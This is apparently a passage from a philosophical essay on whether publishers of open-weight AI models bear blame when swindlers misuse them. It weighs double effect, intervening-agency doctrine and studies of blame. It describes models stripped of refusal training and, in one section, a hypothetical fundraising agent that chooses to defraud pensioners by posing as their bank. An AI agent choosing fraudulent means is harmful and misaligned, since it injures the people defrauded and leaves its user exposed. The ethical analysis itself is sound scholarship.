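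Kadish did not want a new crime of reckless complicity, because he thought America already overused criminal law. He concluded that the main obstacle was an individualist ethic, under which people are responsible for what they do and not for what others choose to do. But his doubts about punishment do not apply to blame, and the man who gave away the combination behaved badly whether or not a court should convict him.

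### Harm as a side effect

Many philosophers think it is harder to justify harm that one intends than harm that one merely foresees. This idea is the basis of the doctrine of double effect, which people usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. The standard illustration compares two pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing the explosion will kill as many civilians nearby. According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly, but the terror bomber is not.

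The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version of the doctrine with four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for allowing the bad effect must be serious enough. Many modern defenders add that the person must try to minimize the harm.

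A publisher who releases an unrestricted model so that companies can test their own security will usually meet the first three conditions. Publishing a model isn't wrong in itself, he doesn't want anyone to commit fraud, and the companies would benefit just as much if nobody did. So the woman's loss is a side effect of his release. But he still has to show that the benefit was important enough and that he looked for a safer way to provide it. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't defend himself by saying he only meant to relieve the pain. Likewise, the publisher has a weak defense in saying he only foresaw the fraud if he could easily have given the model to those companies alone.

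The doctrine is harder to apply to a man who sells an unrestricted model to swindlers for a fixed fee, paid in advance. He knows what they will do with it, but he wants only the fee and would be content if every victim got her money back. If we judge his intentions by what would have disappointed him, we have to conclude that he did not intend anyone's loss, which seems to excuse him too easily.

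Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber strictly needs the civilians only to look dead until the government surrenders, so he could say that their deaths are a side effect. Philippa Foot answered that killing people is too close to making them look dead for anyone to intend only the second. But McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, doubts that closeness can settle what someone intends. He imagines someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. It seems that she can intend only to stop her attacker, even though she knows that the flames will kill him. If closeness means that the bomber intends to kill, it seems to mean that she does too.

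Warren Quinn proposed judging instead whether the agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The terror bomber does this because his plan requires civilians to be where the bombs fall, whereas the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if they were not there. Quinn held that the terror bomber's kind of harm needs a stronger justification.

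Under his test, someone who sells a model to swindlers for a percentage of the stolen money involves the woman in his plan, because he needs her to pay, but someone who charges a fixed fee does not, because he needs only customers. It would be strange if a seller could improve his moral position so much by changing how he charges. Selling for a fixed fee is still wrong under double effect, though, because earning a fee is nowhere near a serious enough reason to help people steal. For most releases, too, the verdict will depend on how good the publisher's reasons were, so we can usually reach it without solving the problem of closeness.

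### Whether a bad intention makes a release wrong

Suppose two people publish identical copies of an unrestricted model on the same day, with the same description, and the benefits of publishing are large enough to justify the risk. One wants to help security testers, while the other hopes pensioners will lose their savings. The second is plainly a worse person, but it is less clear that he has done anything impermissible.

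Philosophers disagree about whether the permissibility of an action depends on the agent's intentions. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* mentions an exchange on this question between T. M. Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that permissibility generally does not depend on intentions. Judith Jarvis Thomson had defended a similar view with a story about a pilot ordered to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks whether he may do it. Thomson thought it would be bizarre to reply that it depends on what he would be intending as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own mind.

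On this view, intentions mainly affect how we should judge the person. They can also matter indirectly, as Scanlon accepts, because they help us predict what the person will do next. A publisher who hopes for fraud is more likely to answer a swindler's questions or fix a fault that spoils the letters. But then we can object to this further help, which makes his conduct more harmful than the other publisher's.

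McMahan's examples support the opposite view. In one, it is starting to rain, and you ask your rich uncle to go out and roll up your car windows. You sensibly ignore the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, but it does. In the other, you send him out to the car hoping that lightning will strike him, because you want to inherit his money. You make the same request and expose him to the same risk in both cases, but to McMahan the difference in intention seems "entirely to transform the morality of the action".

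Quinn thought that a bad intention makes an act worse only if the act would violate someone's rights anyway. The example is also a problem for this view, because asking a man to roll up some car windows violates no one's rights.

Scanlon's supporters can reply that the greedy nephew is wicked but has done nothing impermissible. It would be odd to tell him that, because he hates his uncle, he must leave his windows open and let the seats get soaked. That seems right, and it suggests that we are horrified by the nephew's character.

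A better argument against Scanlon is that people can't justify what they did with reasons that played no part in their decision. In an 1850 English case, a constable named Dadson shot an escaping wood thief in the leg. The law allowed him to shoot a fleeing felon, and the thief's earlier convictions made him one, but Dadson did not know about them. The court upheld Dadson's conviction. If the court was right, a publisher who cares only about ruining pensioners cannot defend himself by mentioning the security testers.

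Even so, the two sides disagree only about releases that a decent person could have justified. If the benefits didn't justify the risk, the release was wrong whatever the publisher intended, though his intention affects how much we should blame him. A judge who knows little about a publisher's motives can therefore work out whether publishing was wrong.

### The publisher who does not care

Some publishers might say that they neither want misuse nor care about it. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe tested how people react to such indifference. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at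 all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which has the predicted effect.

Most people who read about the harm (82 percent) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same. Knobe also asked people to rate blame or praise from 0 to 6. Across this experiment and a similar one about soldiers, blame averaged 4.8 and praise only 1.4.

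The result held up when *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with thousands of people in many countries, and the difference was even larger. Its meaning is less certain. *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did. Few said that he had harmed the environment "intentionally" when they could instead say he had done so "knowingly", an option Knobe's yes-or-no question had not given them. The paper also found that people's answers depended on how much the chairman seemed to want the harm.

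These findings are a problem for the doctrine of double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we may be calling a harm intended because we already disapprove of it. Most of us would say that someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save five people does not intend the workman's death. But if the person diverts it to save a rare wildflower, we may be tempted to say that he does intend the death. If our disapproval is why we call the death intended, we can't use the intention to explain why one act is wrong and the other is not.

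A publisher who announces that he does not care about misuse is, strictly speaking, risking it knowingly rather than intending it, though people will probably say that he intended it. His announcement is still a poor defence, because it shows that he had thought about misuse and suggests that he did not weigh other people's losses before he published. If the release turns out to be unjustified, he deserves more blame than a publisher who took the same risk reluctantly after looking for ways to reduce it, though both were wrong to take it.

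### Names, advertisements and conditions of access

Few publishers will admit that they want to help criminals, so a judge has to infer their purpose from what they do, starting with how they name and advertise their models. Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face that their publishers promote for cyberattacks. The makers of one say they tested it by having it produce ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face had taken down another, whose name included the words "offensive cyber".

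The word "offensive" is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it looks, because it is a standard term in security testing, where companies pay testers to attack their systems and find the holes before criminals do. Mentioning ransomware is more suspicious, although a tester might want a harmless imitation of it to see how a company would cope. A model named after a specific crime, such as stealing pensions, would leave much less room for doubt.

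Advertising also affects the risk itself. If a publisher promotes a model on a forum for scammers, more scammers will use it, so the advertisement counts against him even if we never learn what he wanted.

According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a startup in Palo Alto advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and promotes its latest model for offensive security work that other models refuse. But a spokesperson said that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. These limits suggest that, despite its slogan, the company does not want its customers to do just anything. They also make it harder for the company to argue that a model must either refuse too much or refuse nothing. Since the company can choose which refusals to keep, it is fair to ask why it did not keep more.

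A model's documentation can reveal more about the publisher's purpose than the model's name does. A page of sample letters from imaginary banks suggests a different purpose from a page of questions that the original model wrongly refused to answer, such as how a particular poison affects the body. A warning against illegal use shows very little about what the publisher wants, because writing one takes almost no effort. It does show that he had thought about illegal use, so he can't easily claim later that he didn't foresee it.

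Conditions of access deserve more weight when the publisher gives something up by imposing them. Stokel-Walker mentions a stripped model whose files people can download only after accepting conditions. A swindler will accept them if that only means ticking a box. A publisher who checks people's identities and turns some away is giving up downloads to keep his model from criminals, which he would not do if he wanted criminals to have it.

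## Weighing the user's free choice to do harm

A publisher who did nothing to keep criminals away from a model can still argue that nobody forced a swindler to cheat people with it. The swindler is an adult who knew what he was doing and could have stopped at any time. It is natural to think that such a choice relieves the supplier of responsibility. English and American criminal courts have a doctrine to this effect, which is a strong statement of the publisher's defence.

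### The doctrine and its reasons

The doctrine owes its modern form to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. Suppose one person creates a dangerous situation and a second person, who is not working with the first, exploits it. According to Hart and Honoré, the first person normally escapes criminal responsibility if the second person's intervention was "free, deliberate, and informed". Glanville Williams, who defended the doctrine in 1989, set out the exceptions, none of which covers the swindler. The first person remains responsible if the second is a child, is of unsound mind, does not know what he is doing, or is under pressure that the first person created.

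The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the doctrine in *Kennedy (No 2)*, a case that Antje du Bois-Pedain (2021) discusses in *Novus Actus and Beyond*. Kennedy had supplied heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The court held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. A publisher should be wary of relying on this precedent, since the man who died had chosen to inject the heroin himself. Perhaps we should leave people free to take risks with their own bodies, but the woman who lost her savings did not choose to take any risk.

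Part of the doctrine's appeal is that it treats adults with respect. If a dog bites a child, we ask who let it off the lead, but asking that about an adult who commits fraud seems to treat him as less than a person. Williams accepted that scientists can study the causes of human behaviour, and that a judge may consider those causes when sentencing. But he insisted that when we decide who is responsible, we should treat a person's own will as the first cause of his actions.

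The doctrine also protects everyone else's freedom. Without a limit like this, shopkeepers and taxi drivers might have to question everyone they served. We can get on with our lives only if we may normally assume that other adults will obey the law.

Ordinary judgments seem to support it too. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on psychology experiments and finds good evidence for Hart and Honoré's claim that people looking for an event's cause tend to pick out a free choice or something abnormal. However, this is evidence about how people think, and they could be mistaken. Even Sanford Kadish, who thought the view deeply ingrained, admitted its origin was "a bit mysterious".

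### Cases that the doctrine does not fit

Du Bois-Pedain argues that the doctrine has never fitted the courts' decisions well. For example, a police officer shoots at a gunman who is using a hostage as a shield, and kills the hostage. The officer's shot was voluntary enough for the hostage's family to win damages for negligence, yet criminal courts still hold the gunman responsible for the death. A man who stabs someone also usually remains responsible for the death even if a doctor treated the wound negligently, and the doctor may be criminally responsible as well.

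In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. He survived with terrible injuries and constant pain, and doctors in Belgium eventually ended his life, lawfully and at his request. The doctors had to check that his choice was deliberate and informed, but the Court of Appeal still ruled that a jury could consider whether she had murdered him. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

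A defender of the doctrine could reply that the officer, the doctors and the dying man were all responding to a predicament someone else had forced on them. The swindler, who faced no such predicament, came across a useful tool and decided to exploit it, which is the kind of choice Hart and Honoré had in mind.

An English civil case, *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), is therefore a better comparison. A decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because thieves were the people he should have locked out.

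The same reasoning applies to refusals. Developers train models to refuse fraudulent requests mainly to stop people who freely choose to make them. If that free choice always relieved the publisher of responsibility, nobody could ever be at fault for leaving out a safeguard against misuse, however easy it was to add and however likely the misuse. So a publisher that had a duty to provide refusals can't escape it by citing the choice those refusals were meant to thwart. The doctrine is more useful to a publisher that had no such duty, though that publisher hardly needs it.

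Hart and Honoré's own test raises another difficulty. Like John Mackie's theory, it counts any necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions as a cause. Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* applies the test to someone who sells a murderer his gun. The seller counts as a cause of the death, even if the murderer could have got a gun elsewhere. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to accept that helping a criminal is straightforwardly causal, but their test seems to imply it. If the test is right, the seller is a cause of the death despite the murderer's free choice, which at most changes how much the seller has to answer for.

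### Whether each free choice reduces responsibility

The philosopher Adam Hosein defends a milder view. He thinks that each free choice other people make between a person's contribution and the resulting harm reduces that person's responsibility, but doesn't necessarily remove it. Hosein was writing about war, specifically whether civilians who make weapons bear enough responsibility for unjust killings that the victims may kill them in self-defence.

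On his view, the reduction in responsibility depends on how many other people act before the harm occurs and how freely each of them acts. Suppose an officer orders a mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to shoot several other people if the mayor refuses. The mayor has so little real choice that the officer remains almost entirely responsible. But a munitions worker's shell is used only because of decisions by politicians, generals and soldiers, who have much more choice, so the worker is much less responsible for the deaths it causes.

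Two imaginary cases make this view hard to accept. In both, ten people decide to build up a small fire in a house where they know the owner is trapped. In the first, they stand in a line and pass logs forward, and only the person at the front throws them on the fire. In the second, they stand in a circle and each throws logs on. On Hosein's view, the person at the back of the line should be much less responsible than he would be in the circle, because nine other people's free choices come between him and the owner's death. But it seems absurd that he could reduce his responsibility for burning a man alive by choosing where to stand.

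Hosein might answer that these ten people are acting as a team, whereas a developer and a swindler are not. That answer doesn't cover a man who tells the Nazi authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman in their attic. He belongs to no team, and a series of officials must act before anyone kills her, but he still bears heavy responsibility for her death.

The informer knows what the officials will do. In other cases, Hosein's view probably seems right because people further back in a chain usually know less about where it leads. An assistant selling guns in a shop can't tell which customer is planning a robbery, while a friend who lends the robber a gun for the purpose knows. If people can foresee the same things, their places in the chain seem to make no difference.

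A longer chain of choices between a model's release and the harm doesn't always make the harm harder to foresee. When safeguards can be removed, few swindlers may know how to do it, so a skilled person who removes them can make fraud more likely, even though the fraud then depends on one more person's choice.

Counting choices also gives odd results when applied to a release. A developer might post its model on its own website or on a more popular hosting platform. The host's decision to accept the file would add one more free choice between the developer and the fraud, but it would be strange if that made the developer less responsible.

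### Full blame for another person's crime

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, goes further than Hosein's critics, arguing that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. He compares two ways a man called Stringer might bring about the death of his enemy, Mouzone.

In one case, Stringer points a gun at Mouzone and pulls the trigger, knowing he has an 80 percent chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of a violent man called Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he wants Omar to kill Mouzone, and he knows there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will. Omar could resist the urge to take revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

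As far as Blomberg knows, no legal system would convict Stringer of anything for telling Omar the truth. But he thinks Stringer is just as much to blame for the killing as if he had shot the victim himself. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only the movements of his own body, whether of his finger or of his lips and tongue, and the bullet or Omar does the rest. On his view, Stringer is responsible for the death because his movement caused it in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, which is equally true in both cases.

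Blomberg finds it implausible that nothing can cause a truly free act. An opponent might say this to deny that Stringer caused Omar's act, but it would make it hard to understand how we can ask a stranger for directions and get an answer. Blomberg also imagines that Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar, who has the antidote, keeps it in his pocket. Omar could decide whether the poison killed Mouzone, but Stringer's poison still caused Mouzone's death.

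Another objection is that Omar is too unreliable a weapon. If he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, he might have gone home. But murderers can use unreliable weapons. Someone who kills with a complicated contraption is fully to blame if it works as planned, even if almost any part could have failed.

Blomberg's best argument may be a third version of the story, in which Mouzone is innocent and Stringer persuades Omar with forged evidence. Many people would then hold Stringer responsible for the killing. Yet Stringer can predict Omar's reaction equally well whether his story is true or false, so it is hard to see why he should be responsible only if he lies. Perhaps the lie leaves Omar less to blame, and we assume that Stringer must therefore be more to blame. Blomberg calls this the "pie model" of blame and rejects it, because there is no fixed amount of blame for a crime to share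 out among the people involved.

If that is right, a publisher can't defend himself just by showing that the swindler is completely to blame, since both could be. A gang member who publishes a model so that the gang can cheat pensioners is fully to blame for the frauds, whichever of the four releases he chooses. Adding flimsy refusals for show and waiting for a modifier to strip them would not reduce his blame.

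Most publishers are not like this, and Blomberg's argument is about intended harm. He thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's crime can be to blame for it, but less than fully, and he sets omissions aside. The blame is reduced because the person did not intend the harm, as when we compare a reckless driver with a murderer, and not because someone else freely chose to commit the crime. Suppose a careless firm sells accounting software with a fault that wipes out people's savings, and a careless publisher releases a model that a swindler uses to steal people's savings. If the risk, the loss and the state of mind are the same in both cases, Blomberg's reasoning suggests that the firm and the publisher are equally to blame.

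People who think we are responsible only for what we directly control will reject this argument, and Blomberg admits that he assumes they are wrong. They would judge the publisher entirely on the decision to release the model, whatever the swindler then did with it. Their view wouldn't help a reckless publisher much, because the release would be just as blameworthy if nobody ever misused the model.

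Blomberg suggests a more modest role for the traditional doctrine. Courts often can't find out what someone foresaw when he passed on information, so the law may be sensible to treat a later person's free choice as ending the earlier person's liability. That would be a reason to be careful about convicting publishers, but it doesn't apply to a publisher whose own messages show what he expected.

### What the swindler does to the publisher

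Most of this debate is about whether the later person's choice makes the earlier person less guilty. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, considers the later person's guilt instead, and concludes that taking advantage of someone else's mistake increases it.

In Bazargan-Forward's main example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages some property. If the worker remembers the keys and watches on a security camera as the vandal approaches, he is at her mercy. His carelessness will have done no damage if she walks past, but if she climbs in, he will have contributed to the damage and may owe compensation for it. She would be using what he did for a purpose that he rejects, and making him answerable for the result. Bazargan-Forward therefore thinks that she wrongs the worker as well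 as the owners of the property. If a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall instead, the worker would be just as answerable, but nobody would have wronged him.

This explains why the swindler can seem worse than the publisher without implying that his choice excuses the publisher. The vandal's additional wrong doesn't reduce the compensation the worker owes. It also explains why a developer that made a real effort to add refusals may feel betrayed by a modifier. If the developer was wrong to release the model, the swindler who uses the stripped version wrongs the developer as well as the woman.

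The publisher can claim that the swindler wronged him in this way only if two conditions hold. First, he must reject the swindler's purpose, so the gang member who publishes the model has no complaint, and a publisher who doesn't care what people do with his model probably has none either. Second, the release must have been wrong. If it was justified, the publisher owes nothing for the fraud, so the swindler has not made him liable for anything.

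Even a publisher who meets both conditions may be in no position to complain. Bazargan-Forward imagines a lazy man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window as he drives through a high-crime part of town. Someone picks up one of the guns and commits a murder with it. On this theory, the murderer has wronged the lazy man, but the lazy man would be grossly hypocritical to say so. A publisher who releases a dangerous model without caring how it is used is in much the same position. The wrong to the publisher is also normally small compared with the wrong to the woman who lost her savings.

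### The positions applied to the four releases

None of these philosophers discusses AI models, but we can work out roughly what each position implies about them. The never-added and own-removal cases share a column because, in both, the swindler's choice is the only one that comes between the developer's actions and the fraud.

| Position | Never-added and own-removal cases: the developer | Third-party-removal case: the modifier | Removable-safeguard case: the developer |
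| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hart and Honoré | The swindler's choice relieves the developer | The swindler's choice relieves the modifier | The swindler's choice relieves the developer |
| Hosein | One free choice reduces responsibility | One free choice reduces responsibility | Two free choices reduce it further |
| Hosein's critics | Responsibility depends on how foreseeable the fraud was | The same | Responsibility depends on how foreseeable both the stripping and the fraud were |
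| Blomberg | Full blame if the developer wanted the fraud, less if it was reckless or negligent | The same | The same, although two people intervene |
| Bazargan-Forward | The swindler may wrong the developer too | The swindler may wrong the modifier too | The swindler may wrong the developer too |

Only Hosein thinks that the number of people who intervene matters in itself, and the line and the circle are a serious problem for his view. Most plausibly, the swindler's choice matters mainly because it affects what a publisher could foresee. It can also matter because people are entitled to assume that other adults will behave decently, though that assumption weakens when a publisher gives a model to thousands of them.

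### Strangers in their thousands

The publisher of an open-weight model usually knows nothing about the swindler who uses it, because the publisher chose to let anyone download it. A seller is normally entitled to serve a customer he has no reason to suspect, but a shop assistant can also turn away a customer who asks which knife is best for stabbing someone. The publisher has given up that opportunity with every user, so he can't treat his ignorance as simply bad luck.

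The risk of a release also depends on the number of users. Like Kadish, Bazargan-Forward points out that someone who harms people only through another person's choice usually creates a smaller risk. If one downloader in 500 attempts a fraud, as before, and half of all attempts succeed, giving the model to one stranger creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a successful fraud, while a swindler's own attempt creates a 1-in-2 chance. But with 10,000 downloads, the publisher should expect about ten successful frauds, which makes the release as a whole riskier than any single swindler's attempt.

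A publisher can predict roughly how much misuse to expect, even though each swindler who misuses the model chooses freely and could have behaved better. Similarly, a hotel manager can't say which of next year's guests will steal a towel, and no guest has to, but the manager can still order replacements in advance.

Planning for dishonest users does not insult honest ones, just as a library that puts security tags in its books is not accusing any particular reader of theft. Respect for other people's choices is a good reason to presume that a particular stranger is honest, but not to make decisions as though ten thousand strangers all were.

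### When the model chooses the harmful means

So far the swindler has chosen the fraud and the model has only helped, but an AI agent can also choose harmful means itself. Suppose the treasurer of a village hall downloads an agent and asks it to raise money for a new roof, and the agent decides to write to pensioners posing as their bank. This is more like the gale moving the bulldozer than the vandal stealing it, because the treasurer never chose fraud. No free and informed human choice therefore relieves the publisher of responsibility.

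It is doubtful that the model itself can be the new agent, because on Williams's version of the doctrine a new agent is a person who *replaces* the earlier one as the person responsible. Blomberg's conditions for responsibility, which are together sufficient, include the ability to feel and understand emotions such as guilt and indignation. Even if a future model had that ability, his argument against the pie model implies that its guilt would not reduce the publisher's. If refusal training would have stopped the letters, a publisher who left it out or removed it has no human criminal to blame instead. The treasurer may be at fault for not checking what the agent was sending, but that is a much smaller wrong than fraud.

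Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such cases. In five online studies, British and American adults read about an AI that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated everyone involved, including the AI, from 0 to 100 on blame and on how much they had caused the losses.

In the second study, blame depended heavily on who chose the hacking. When a user told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts, participants gave the user an average blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores were almost the same in a third version, in which the AI also set its own goal.

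The third study swapped the roles. An AI told a man to make money quickly, and he decided to hack the bank. Participants rated the man's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. So they blamed a man who chose the crime more than an AI that had done the same, which suggests they do see a free human choice as special. But this comparison covers only blame for whoever chose the crime, and the doctrine is about whether that choice excuses someone else.

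The fourth study is more relevant to a release, because it added the AI's developer. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and analysed the answers of 159. Of these, 81 read a version in which the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banks' systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. A malicious user then ordered the AI to break into the accounts. The other 78 read a version in which the developer had not tested the AI's security properly, and the user only asked it to make money quickly. Each cell below gives the average score for the first version, then the second.

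| | User | AI | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | 87.5, 36.4 | 49.2, 68.5 | 77.8, 82.2 |
| Caused the losses | 85.7, 38.1 | 54.3, 73.3 | 77.9, 81.8 |
| Could foresee the losses | 71.3, 25.1 | 53.5, 60.5 | 80.8, 61.7 |

Participants blamed the developer about equally in the two versions, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), although they thought the developer who had seen the test results could foresee much more. The study can't establish that people consider failing to test as bad as ignoring a warning, because the versions also differed in the user's instruction and in who chose the hacking. In the version without proper tests, the user also left the AI alone while he went shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. Any of these differences could have hidden a real difference in how people judge the two developers. The study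 also doesn't compare an act with an omission, since the developer released the AI in both versions.

The malicious user in one version acted freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, yet participants rated the developer's blame only about ten points below his. They evidently did not think his crime cleared the developer. They also thought the losses would have been more likely to occur without this user (59 out of 100) than without the developer (29).

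Participants again did not divide a fixed amount of blame between the user and the developer. A malicious user scored 87 in the second study, where the story included no developer, and a similar user scored almost the same when the story included a reckless developer. But the score for the user who only asked for money fell from 50 to 36 when the developer was added, even though in the new story he also left the AI unsupervised. Perhaps people blame a careless person less when they find someone worse to blame, but don't do the same for a criminal. These comparisons are between separate groups who read slightly different stories, so they are suggestive at best.

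The study also does not show how people would judge an open-weight developer. The AI in the story was a service with millions of users, and participants may have assumed that its developer, unlike an open-weight one, could watch for crimes and stop them.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

If people blame an AI that can't pay compensation or stand trial, somebody else may have to bear its share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated who that would be by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI had contributed to an accidental harm. The four cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data, and each juror judged two of them. The jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot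 bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One juror gave 65 percent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a firm's data and none to the company behind the AI, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". That juror's reasoning is very close to Hart and Honoré's, except that the later agent is a machine.

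Three jurors in the manuscript case show how the AI's share of fault could be reassigned. Each first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. When the AI was removed, one juror moved its 15 percent to the company. Another increased the remaining shares in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and reduced the company's to 30.

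Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on what we think should happen to the AI's share. If the company ought to absorb all of it, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73 percent). If everyone's share may increase in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of the 95 judgments for which they could calculate this (27 percent).

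There is a good case for the stricter standard. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a company could otherwise avoid this liability by giving the same job to an AI. But they do not fully commit to the standard, and it would be hard to apply to a downloaded model, because a person who runs one on their own computer is both the user and the deployer.

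The village treasurer would be in that position, and a jury might well assign him the AI's share of the fault. That would be fair if he knew that the agent was prone to cheating people. But if the publisher had described the agent as safe for ordinary fundraising, he would be blamed for a danger that the publisher had created and was much better placed to discover.

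## Testing the claim that the harm would have happened anyway

A publisher can accept that he enabled a fraud and that the swindler's free choice doesn't excuse him, but still say that the woman would have lost her savings even without his model. Politicians defend arms sales in the same way. After Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this defence the inconsequence argument.

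For a model release, the defence takes three forms:

- The information is already public, so the model tells a user only what he could have looked up.
- Other people would have stripped the model if this modifier had not.
- Equivalent models are already available, so the swindler would have used one of those.

Each is a claim that the marginal risk of the release is close to zero. A publisher who relies on one has to show that it is true and that its truth would excuse him.

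### Franz, Hans and the second assassin

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses the case to argue against the theory that a person does harm only if the harm would not have happened without him. That theory implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. She adds that Hans's readiness to take over "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

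In Howard-Snyder's other case, an assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor, and a second assassin, Baxter, will do it if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots Victor. Jonathan Bennett thought that a person's part in an outcome is positive only if most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it. The case is a problem for this view because most of what Sassan could have done would still have left Victor dead. Bennett replied that Sassan at least made Victor die at that exact moment. Howard-Snyder answered by adjusting the timing so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment.

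A publisher is more like Franz than Sassan. Sassan could have saved Victor by shooting Baxter, but a publisher usually can't stop his rivals from publishing. So it matters that Franz is guilty even if he could not have saved his victim. If Hans's readiness excused Franz, then Franz's readiness would excuse Hans, and a prisoner surrounded by enough willing torturers would have no complaint against any of them.

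### When the substitute is another supplier

Franz does harm, but a publisher most plausibly enables it. We can test whether this difference matters with the case in which Sue takes away the rock that would have stopped a cart from hitting Bill. Suppose someone else will move the rock if Sue doesn't. If Sue moves it for fun, she still seems to behave badly.

Barry's account of harm makes this hard to explain, because it rests on the victim's complaint that he would be fine if the other person were not around. Bill can't make that complaint about Sue when someone else would have moved the rock. But Franz's victim can't make it about Franz either, so the difficulty is no reason to excuse enablers in particular.

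The fact that someone else would do the harm anyway can still affect what justifies an act. In a case from Bernard Williams that Christensen discusses, a soldier is about to murder twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, kills one. Many philosophers who think it is normally wrong to kill one person to save others think that Jim may accept. They would not let him kill someone from a neighbouring village whom the soldier had no plans to kill, so it must matter to them that this villager will die anyway. In Victor Tadros's variation, the soldier means to kill only one villager, and will give Jim some jellybeans for doing it instead. Jim would surely be wrong to accept, although the villager would be no worse off.

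The fact that a harm would happen anyway does not justify taking part in it, but it may allow a serious reason to justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. Enabling harm already seems easier to justify than doing it, so a publisher who wants to help companies test their security could have a good defence if swindlers already have equivalent models. A publisher who wants a high download count lacks a serious reason, much like Jim with the jellybeans.

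Christensen points out that Jim would intend to kill, while many arms exporters only foresee what their customers will do. He still thinks exporters act disrespectfully when they treat other people's vulnerability, and the existence of other willing suppliers, as a chance to make money. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but by relieving it. The criticism applies to someone who sells unrestricted models to swindlers, but much less to a researcher who gives one away.

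Christensen's main reply to the exporters is that an arms sale can insult its victims, who may reasonably take it as a sign that the seller does not care about them. This insult adds to the harm even when the weapons do not. His reply is less useful against most model releases, because the woman who lost her savings will probably never learn which model generated the letters.

Someone who gives information to a wrongdoer has a better excuse if it was already public than if someone else would have provided it. If a man asks when the bank closes and I read him the sign on its door, I have done very little for him, even if he turns out to be a robber. He already had what he needed, and whoever put up the sign did nothing wrong. But a modifier who says that others would have removed the model's safeguards relies on people who have not acted yet and who would also be at fault if they did.

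### What a publisher has to find out first

Christensen gives two cases in which a seller turns out to have made no difference but is still open to criticism. In the first, the seller goes ahead despite evidence suggesting that nobody else is offering the weapons, and it later emerges that other suppliers were. In the second, the evidence would have shown that the sale made no difference, but the official who approved it never looked.

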